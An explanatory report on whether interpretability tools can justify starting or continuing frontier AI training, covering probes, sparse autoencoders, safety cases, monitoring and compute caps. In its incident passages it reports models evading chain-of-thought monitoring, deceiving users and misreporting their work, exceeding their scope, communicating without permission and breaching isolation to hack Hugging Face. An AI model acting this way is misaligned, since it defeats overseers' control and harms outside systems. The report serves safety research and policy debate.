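# Using interpretability to decide whether an AI training run may start or continue

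## Why a decision to resume training goes beyond what interpretability can inspect

Interpretability is the study of how an artificial neural network represents concepts internally and combines them to produce an output. Researchers hope to use it as a safety check, because a model's answers alone may not reveal that it is deceptive or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some training of its most capable models and had to decide what evidence would justify resuming. A decision to resume training concerns a model that nobody has trained yet, so interpretability tools, which work on existing models, cannot inspect that model.

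### How a training run produces a model

A large language model consists of a fixed structure and an enormous set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers choose the structure, the training data and how the model's output is scored, but the training process sets the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Someone who reads a model's code therefore learns little about how the model will behave.

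A training run usually starts from random weights. At each step the computer takes a batch of text and has the model predict every next token (a word or a piece of one). It then expresses the error of those predictions as a single number, the loss. For each weight it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and it shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

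θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the full set of weights after step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (one for each weight) and η is a small number that sets the size of the shift. The methods companies use refine this formula but keep its basic form. Each set of weights depends on the one before it, and nobody knows how to compute the final weights without going through the steps.

During training, the computer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers first wanted checkpoints so that a hardware failure would make them lose hours of work rather than weeks. A checkpoint is also a complete model, so researchers can load it, give it text and study it as they would a finished model.

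Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of a run, trains a model to predict text. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Post-training trains it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good responses, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RL the model often acts, for example by writing and running code or using other software, rather than only predicting text as it does in pretraining. RL also brings the risk of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

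### What the tools examine

Developers can learn something about a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts, but this source is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better able to control its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information there. The model sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. Because of these results, OpenAI saw a need to develop audits that go beyond the written reasoning. Interpretability is the main candidate for such audits.

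A probe is a small classifier that detects one property chosen in advance. When a model processes text, its artificial neurons produce numbers called activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the simplest kind of probe with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers feed it many texts about cats, average the activations and get, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Those numbers define a "cat direction", and the probe measures how closely the activations for a new text point the same way. If they are [0.7, 0.1, 0.3], the cosine of the angle between the two directions is about 0.99, and the probe classifies the text as being about cats. If they are [0, 0.9, 0.1], the cosine is only about 0.04, so the probe rejects it. A probe built from texts about pets may miss the cats in a zoology paper. Probes also detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, so a direction may accompany a concept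 even if the model doesn't use that direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network used to look for concepts that nobody has listed beforehand. A model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over several. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". The SAE learns to rewrite the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Each position in the list is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one concept. In a toy model of 512 neurons, researchers found a feature that seemed to stand for "God". According to Astral Codex Ten, in later work on larger models, a feature with that label might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams got different features from the same model.

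Even when a feature clearly represents a concept, it does not show how the model uses that concept. Anthropic, another leading AI company, found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when its model Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions on a computer. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, because they were also part of the reasoning that restrained it.

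To find out what a concept does, researchers trace circuits, sets of components that together carry out one piece of computation. For example, working out which currency people use in the country that contains the Eiffel Tower involves identifying France, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, "the euro". Anthropic's researchers found the concept of France active inside Claude at this intermediate step, and when they replaced it with China, the answer changed to match. A full account of the circuit would trace every step from the question to the answer. These steps may not resemble the ones a person would take. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform, a technique from signal analysis. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

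### The timing argument

All of these methods take the same input, a set of weights and the activity those weights produce. That gives rise to a short argument:

1. Interpretability needs weights to examine.
2. A company decides whether to resume training before the new weights exist.
3. So no direct inspection of the new model can support the decision.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is true because of how interpretability tools work. How far the premise about timing holds depends on what the company is resuming. If it starts a new pretraining run, the only weights are random, and studying them would be pointless. If it continues a run that it stopped halfway, researchers can examine the last checkpoint for as long as they like. They can also examine the pretrained model from which a new RL run normally starts. In both of these cases, they can learn about the model the company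 is starting from, but not what further training will add to it, which is what the company needs to know to make the decision.

Undesirable behaviour can grow during a training run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an RL run in which copies of a model, working as agents on separate tasks, communicated with one another without permission. Severe cases and complex cheating both became more frequent as training went on. A reassuring inspection at the start of that run would have been little evidence of how the model would behave by the end.

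Behavioural tests have the same limit as interpretability, because they also need an existing model to test. Before a run, a company can directly inspect the training data, the tasks and graders, the computers that isolate the model from the internet, and the monitoring. A flaw in any of these is a good reason to wait. But because developers do not understand how training produces a model's mechanisms, finding no flaws does not establish what kind of model will emerge.

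An AI developer can still infer something about a model it has not yet trained by studying smaller or earlier ones, much as aircraft makers learn from wind-tunnel models before they build a full-sized plane. This inference assumes that what holds for the existing models will also hold for the new one. How safe that assumption is remains an open question, and Sharkey and colleagues list predicting the capabilities that arise during training or fine-tuning among the field's unsolved problems.

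The argument is also much weaker once training begins, because every checkpoint after the first few thousand steps is an existing model with new weights to inspect. If a company inspects a run at ten evenly spaced points, it is never more than a tenth of the run past its last inspection. Permission to continue still covers weights that do not exist yet, and a tenth of the steps may bring much more than a tenth of the change, but the company has to predict only one interval ahead instead of a whole run. However, by the time of the first informative checkpoint, the company has already spent computing power and holds a partly trained model.

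### Release gates and training gates

A gate is a point that a company may not pass until certain conditions are met. The gate's position determines which models are available to examine.

| Gate | What it decides | What testers can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Whether training may start | Smaller and earlier models; the starting checkpoint, if there is one |
| During a run | Whether training may continue | Every checkpoint so far |
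| Before internal use | Whether staff and internal systems may use the model | The model itself |
| Before release | Whether customers may use the model | The finished model |

The gates before and during a run are training gates, but companies have more experience with release gates. OpenAI applied a release gate in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had improved on "model laziness" but fell short in staying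 within its scope and authorization, and in reporting its work to the user. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model went beyond what users had asked of it without checking back for directions. OpenAI chose to focus on making its next models safer.

The timing argument didn't apply to this decision because the model already existed. Testers could run it as often as they wished and compare it with the previous version, and interpretability researchers could have examined its weights. Before OpenAI trained the model, the natural reference point was GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be better still, but it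 was worse on deception. This is a single case, and a serious forecast would use more than one earlier model, but it shows how much a model can differ from a close predecessor.

A release gate protects customers from a flawed product, but it does not prevent harm that a model causes before anyone considers releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release, so a release gate would never have applied to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing before deployment.

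These break-ins happened in testing, when a gate before internal use might still have helped. In the Hugging Face case, though, OpenAI says that agents were already finding unauthorised ways to communicate and to reach the internet before that, during RL runs in May and June. A model in pretraining has no tools and takes no actions, so it is hard to see how it could do direct harm, although pretraining builds the abilities that it later acts with. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk workloads, because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks.

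Training arguably needs no gate if isolation and monitoring are good enough, and the incident lends this some support. OpenAI found in retrospect that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, and it still failed because the models were more capable than the tests allowed for. Containment has to withstand abilities that nobody has measured yet, which is a reason to measure them as they develop.

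Tests on a finished model can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

OpenAI has since moved towards earlier gates. It introduced an alignment evaluation that an Astra-class model must pass before internal use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, gives the clearest statement of a training gate. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The framework that would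 turn this proposal into a working rule was still in preparation.

### Two ways to supply the missing evidence

Before the run, a company can train smaller proxy models by the same recipe, examine them together with earlier models, and argue that the findings will carry over. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned RL run and used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment and check its safeguards. The most demanding version of such an argument would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI regards that standard as a goal, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

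Interpretability can strengthen such a case by showing why a small model behaves well. If the model passes a test for cheating because it represented the situation as a test, there is little reason to expect the same restraint from a larger model in real use. Anthropic probed Claude Mythos Preview for awareness of being tested and, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, found it between 8 and 17% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, some forms of misbehaviour increased modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little.

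The alternative is to grant permission in stages during the run. The company may train up to a certain point, then examine the checkpoint with probes, SAEs and related tools such as crosscoders, which compare features across several checkpoints. It continues only if the results stay within limits fixed in advance, ideally before the run starts, because the pressure to continue grows with the money already spent. This evidence is direct because it comes from the model being trained. But if developers penalise the model for whatever a probe detects, training can shift the concept to another direction in the network's activity that the probe doesn't detect. Developers therefore have to keep the readings they use to decide whether a run may continue out of the training signal.

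Staged permission cannot justify the first stage of training, because there is no checkpoint worth examining yet. A company that relies on it still needs a case based on proxy models to begin, and can then test that case against the checkpoints. Suppose the smaller models gave the company reason to expect no sign of deception a quarter of the way through training, but a probe finds one there. The company has learned something about the current checkpoint, and it also no longer has grounds to trust its forecast for the rest of the run.

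## Making the case for a run before the model exists

Before training starts, a developer can give a regulator an argument about the future model but no measurements of it. The most rigorous form of that argument would be a safety case. The definition of a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) covers only deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning.

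In a case for starting a run, most of the evidence about the model comes from other models. The inference has four steps:

1. Researchers examined a proxy model, meaning a smaller or earlier one, and found it sound.
2. The new run resembles the proxy's run in stated respects.
3. The tools will work on the new model as they did on the proxy.
4. So the risk of starting the run is acceptable.

### The evidence for each step

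The value of the first step depends on how thorough the examination was. A deception probe that finds nothing in the proxy is reassuring only if it would have reacted to a deceptive model. To test this, researchers can train some copies of the proxy to deceive, leave others unaltered, and have colleagues apply the tools without knowing which copies are which. The detection rate is the share of deceptive copies they flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered copies they flag. Deception that researchers train in may be easier to find than deception that arises by itself, so this test may overestimate the detection rate.

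The proxy also has to be capable of the behaviour in question. A small model may stay inside its isolated computer only because it cannot find a way out, and that is little evidence about a model that can. Researchers learn more from a proxy that had both the opportunity and the ability to cheat but did not.

For the second step, the developer lists what the two runs share, such as the data, the network's structure, the RL tasks and the graders. A reviewer can check most of this against the company's records. The runs cannot match in capability, however, because the new run is meant to produce a more capable model.

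Developers can forecast part of that difference from the pretraining loss, L. L is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers often report it as perplexity, e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If L falls from 2.0 to 1.8, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.0. A developer can estimate the loss of a large model by training a series of much smaller ones and extending the curve of their losses.

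Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirms that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on RL, the stage that teaches a model to write code and to be an honest assistant, as he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A loss forecast therefore helps a reviewer judge how far the new model's general ability will be from that of its proxies, but not whether the new model will deceive anyone.

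RL is harder to study in small-scale runs. In the OpenAI run whose agents communicated without permission, severe cases became more frequent as training went on, so a short proxy run might have ended before they appeared.

The third step matters because a developer usually plans to monitor the model and inspect checkpoints as well as rely on a forecast, and those plans fail if the tools do. Researchers will have to build another probe for the new model by the same method they used on the proxy. The two models have different weights and usually different numbers of neurons, so a direction that corresponds to deception in one means nothing in the other. To show that the second probe is likely to have a similar detection rate, researchers need detection rates from models of increasing size.

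*Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable before the case can reach a conclusion. Permission to train as far as the first inspection needs less evidence than permission for the whole run, because the model will be less capable at that point than at the end and the company can still stop. Thieves could steal even a well-behaved model's weights and retrain it for their own purposes, so the case also needs evidence about security, which interpretability cannot supply.

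### Why resemblance is the weakest step

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose that one in ten models made by a certain recipe is deceptive, and that the tools flag 80% of deceptive models and 5% of sound ones. If a proxy passes, the probability that it is deceptive anyway is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the finding carries over to the new model. If it does not carry over, the developer knows no more than before the examination, and the risk returns to one in ten. The risk that the new model is deceptive is then

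0.8 × 2.3% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 3.8%.

Tools that caught every deceptive proxy would lower this only to 2%, all of it from the chance that the proxy was a poor guide. The original one in ten may also be too low for a more capable model. If it is 30% instead, the total risk is 7.8% with the original tools and 6% with perfect ones. Better tools for examining proxies can therefore reduce the risk only so far. To reduce it further, the developer needs better grounds for believing that the proxy resembles the new model.

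Such grounds are hard to obtain. A developer can test its forecasting on models it already has by recording what the older ones imply about the newest, then checking whether the forecast was right. Anyone who extrapolated the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra. But each generation allows only one or two such tests, and a method that failed half the time would still get four forecasts right in a row one time in sixteen. The tools' detection rate is easier to establish, because researchers can make as many flawed proxies as their budget allows and repeat the exercise on the new model's early checkpoints.

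### Two runs on hold

OpenAI's hold on its largest planned RL run followed the outline of this argument. In its statement of 18 August 2026, OpenAI said the smaller-scale training and evaluations were meant to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and establish more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The company was concerned because of the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It had also paused RL training on the latest models it meant to deploy, but only for two weeks.

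At the same time, OpenAI was changing how it trained its most capable models. It applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL, improved the reward models that score behaviour, and increased training on situations where a model could harm outside systems. If these changes work, they make the next model safer, but they also make earlier models less useful as proxies because those were trained differently. New small runs are preferable partly because they can use the revised training methods.

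OpenAI required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training but did not state how much stronger, which tests would supply it, how large the smaller runs would be or who would decide that they had succeeded. Its monitoring rules are much more specific. They cover all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

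The monitoring uses interpretability in its first stage, where activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. The classifiers can help staff stop a run that has gone wrong, but OpenAI did not state any role for them in deciding whether the largest run could begin. In September OpenAI issued initial guidelines for training safety cases, which it expects to revise. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

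In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay did not follow any incident, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Because this was to be a pretraining run, Anthropic would not even have a useful starting checkpoint to examine.

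In the announcement, Amodei named two aims for the delay, better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He gave a minimum length for the delay but no measure of when Anthropic would have achieved those aims. Earlier in the essay, he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it, but the announcement does not make the January start conditional on interpretability results.

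Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell a safety hold from an ordinary delay. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, that after OpenAI's statement some commenters asked what evidence would let users verify that the company had met its requirements. Others wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a reader of Amodei's announcement suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to post-training. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. Nothing indicates that either company was insincere. But if Anthropic starts training in January, outsiders will not be able to tell from the date alone whether it met its standard or just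 waited out the six weeks.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Progress in interpretability would then be a formal condition for training stronger models. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from RL, so a company could stay below the limit in pretraining and still make the model much more capable afterwards. The milestones would also need to be defined as precisely as the limits, but understanding is harder to measure than loss.

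### Risk assessments or caps on research compute

Amodei wants the law to require companies to make a case for a training run before it starts. They would have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could also use a defined administrative process to block internal training that presents an unacceptable risk to the public, as Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which quotes the proposal.

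Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much larger slowdown. The group's main objection to Amodei's approach appears in Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Westover describes safety-case-based pacing as a policy under which a company that wants to deploy a model has to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

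Westover argues that this would stop companies too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. A company can also do harm without deploying anything, because others may steal its models or algorithms. These points are weaker against Amodei's version, which applies from the start of training and includes security. But an assessment of each new model could still miss algorithmic discoveries that a company makes between runs, which are also worth stealing.

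Westover's other main argument is more damaging to a case made before training. He holds that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed to continue, and he expects that dangerous work would go on with the auditors' approval. His argument concerns models that auditors can test. If they cannot reliably judge those, they will do worse with a model they know only through its proxies.

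Lifland agrees that disputed judgements are probably unavoidable, but he supports both the assessments and the government's power to block training because he thinks leaving the decision to the companies would be worse. The two sides therefore agree that companies should assess risk, but disagree about whether those assessments should determine how fast AI develops. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back. Safety-case-based pacing makes restraint depend on risk evaluation, whereas the AI Futures Project wants restraint to begin before risk evaluation is good enough to guide it.

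One way to do that is to cap the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a company logs every job on its chips, classifies each job by whether it advances capabilities, and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor verifies. In the paper's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The auditor has to count and classify chip-hours but does not have to predict how an untrained model will behave.

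Another option is a deployment lag, or waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Amodei supports a version of this too. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several measures would gain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
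| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself |

These figures are rough, their milestones differ, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. That estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, which is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI progress. The delay's value as a gate depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks and whether it would postpone the run again if the evidence were poor.

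Defenders of risk assessment can reply that a cap does not distinguish a dangerous run from a harmless one. A company could stay within its allowance and use all of it on a single reckless RL run. A cap also only postpones the judgement that Westover distrusts, since someone will eventually have to decide whether a particular model is safe to train. Larsen and Dean expect that a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

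Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities research causes a further problem. It includes any work that improves capabilities, even if the work also helps safety, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Training a proxy model with a new frontier recipe would probably count. A tight cap could therefore restrict the experiments a developer needs to show that its next run is safe.

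An economic model raises another doubt about cutting capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking computing power from customers and spending it early lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if the chance at full speed is 75%, and to 14% if it is 25%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. But the model assumes that more safety research reliably reduces the danger, and Lifland doubts that a year or two of such research will be enough.

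The AI Futures Project's best reply is that deciding to slow down requires less evidence than approving a particular run. Westover considers the Hugging Face incident and the companies' security failures enough proof that full-speed development is unsafe, so a cap could begin before there is agreement on a pass mark. A company that slows down now also gives up some progress, which is evidence to rivals and foreign governments that it is serious, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe.

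Both arguments depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, though Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A well-run company could often make an honest case for its next run if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, honest assessors would have to refuse frontier runs for years, under intense pressure to lower the standard.

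A regulator could use a cap to limit the overall pace and a risk assessment to decide on each run. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similar to deployment lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Larsen and Dean argue that verified records of computing use would help almost any of these schemes, including those based on safety requirements. An auditor could use such records to confirm that a company had stopped pretraining during a hold, or that the runs it described as small-scale proxies were small.

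## Testing whether the tools keep working as models grow

A developer who uses interpretability to justify a new training run assumes that the tools will work as well on the new model as they did on its smaller proxies. This assumption can fail in three ways. The larger model may produce the same behaviour by a different internal mechanism. It may use the same mechanism, but the method that found it in the small model may miss it in the large one. Or the method may still work but detect a smaller share of cases. Ruling out one failure does not rule out the others, so the developer has to test for each.

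### Whether larger models use the same mechanisms

The clearest evidence that mechanisms persist comes from small models and simple tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A Pythia model with 160 million parameters does this in three stages, using attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group favours "Mary" in the output.

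To see whether other models used the same procedure, the researchers disrupted the heads responsible for each stage and compared the damage with the effect of disrupting every component that could have contributed. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the heads they had identified generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and those in the last stage for more than 70%. But circuits in larger models had more components, and the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used. Heads also took over one another's roles during training, while the procedure stayed the same. A tool tied to one head could therefore stop working even though the model was still solving the task in the same way.

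These results may not extend to frontier models. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could already do, and warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions. Training every model on the same data may also have made them more alike. The largest model in which they traced circuits was more than 300 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

Later research on concepts that matter more for safety has found bigger differences between model sizes. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell a model's deceptive arguments from its honest ones. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than chance. They found about 20 directions related to deception in a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14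 billion. A probe that reads a single direction may therefore capture a smaller share of what a larger model represents about deception.

A model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the layer where a concept is easiest to detect can also change as models grow. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and keep the best. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) did this for evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the best layers were 96% and 97% of the way through the network, but in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models they were only 2% and 3% of the way through. The best layer also moved earlier in Gemma 2, from 89% at 2 billion parameters to 30% at 27 billion. In two small Llama models, however, it was near the middle.

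One possible explanation is that small models react to surface cues that they must process at length, while larger ones recognise the overall situation sooner. Manek is cautious about this explanation because a probe measures where information is easy to read, and the model may use it somewhere else. To find out where the model uses it, researchers would have to alter the activations at each layer and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Even so, a developer who learned from the 3-billion-parameter model to look near the end of the network could miss the strongest signal in the 32-billion-parameter one.

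### Whether the same methods still find them

In 2023, most circuit research concerned models with two layers or about a hundred million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model produces the right letter for a multiple-choice question once it has worked out which answer is correct. They measured how much each component raised the score of the correct letter, then replaced activations with those from a different question to see whether the answer changed. Of the roughly 5,200 components of the kinds they studied, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's score.

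Finding the components proved easier than explaining them. Several heads seemed to pick out "the nth item in a list". This description worked well when the options were labelled A to D, but only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the researchers used random letters instead. A developer who relied on it would therefore have misjudged the model when the format changed slightly. The researchers also found the work very labour-intensive.

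The computing side of the problem has since become easier. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes running core techniques on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one night. Its engineers modified the software that runs the model so that it also recorded activations. This is good evidence that researchers can collect the data they need from a very large model, but not that they will interpret it correctly.

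SAEs also seem to scale well by the usual measure, which is how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations. Researchers have trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and reconstruction error falls along a smooth curve as the number of features grows. However, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows why a bigger SAE may not find correspondingly more of the model's concepts.

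The argument concerns concepts that vary continuously. A model might represent the time of day, for example, as a position on a circle, and the set of these positions is called a feature manifold. An SAE can cover the circle with four features, or reduce its error slightly by using eight or 24 that each respond to a narrower arc. If the concept is very common, these small gains can improve the SAE's total score more than adding one feature for a concept that appears once in a million texts.

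The researchers assume that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a concept falls as n^−β when the SAE spends n features on it. Here α describes how quickly concepts become rare, and β how quickly extra features stop being useful. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N, the total number of features. If β is smaller, it grows only as

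N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.73, so an SAE with ten times as many features finds only 5.4 times as many concepts. In a simulation with a single manifold, which was also the most common concept, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts and used nearly all its other features to represent the manifold.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. If real manifolds are similar, the problem would not arise. The possibility still matters for a training gate, because a concept such as deceiving an overseer may be rare in the SAE's training text, and a low reconstruction error does not show that the SAE has a feature for it. The developer has to check by giving the larger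 model examples of the concept and seeing which features activate.

Researchers also normally have to train a separate SAE for each model and label its features again. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary of features for four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder, which translates its activations into the shared features, and its own decoder, which translates them back. The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate SAEs did.

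The researchers could also attach a new model by training only an encoder and a decoder for it, leaving the features and their labels unchanged. On a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with a partly different architecture, the result was 97% as good as a dedicated SAE. If this also worked across large differences in size, a developer could label features in a proxy and look for the same features in its successor.

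There is no evidence yet that the shared dictionary keeps working as models grow, since it has only been used on models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters. The labels are also incomplete, with only about 11% of label–model pairs passing the researchers' threshold for clarity when each feature had one label for all four models. Scores for what triggers a feature and for how it affects the output correlated at only about 0.5 between models, so the same feature may work somewhat differently in each. Because the dictionary stays fixed, it has no entries for concepts that only the new model has, which are the ones a developer would most want to find.

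### Whether detection rates hold

Most studies that test one detector on models of several sizes report an AUROC or a balanced accuracy instead of a detection rate. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive cases the detector flags and the share of honest cases it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures, and a perfect detector scores 1.

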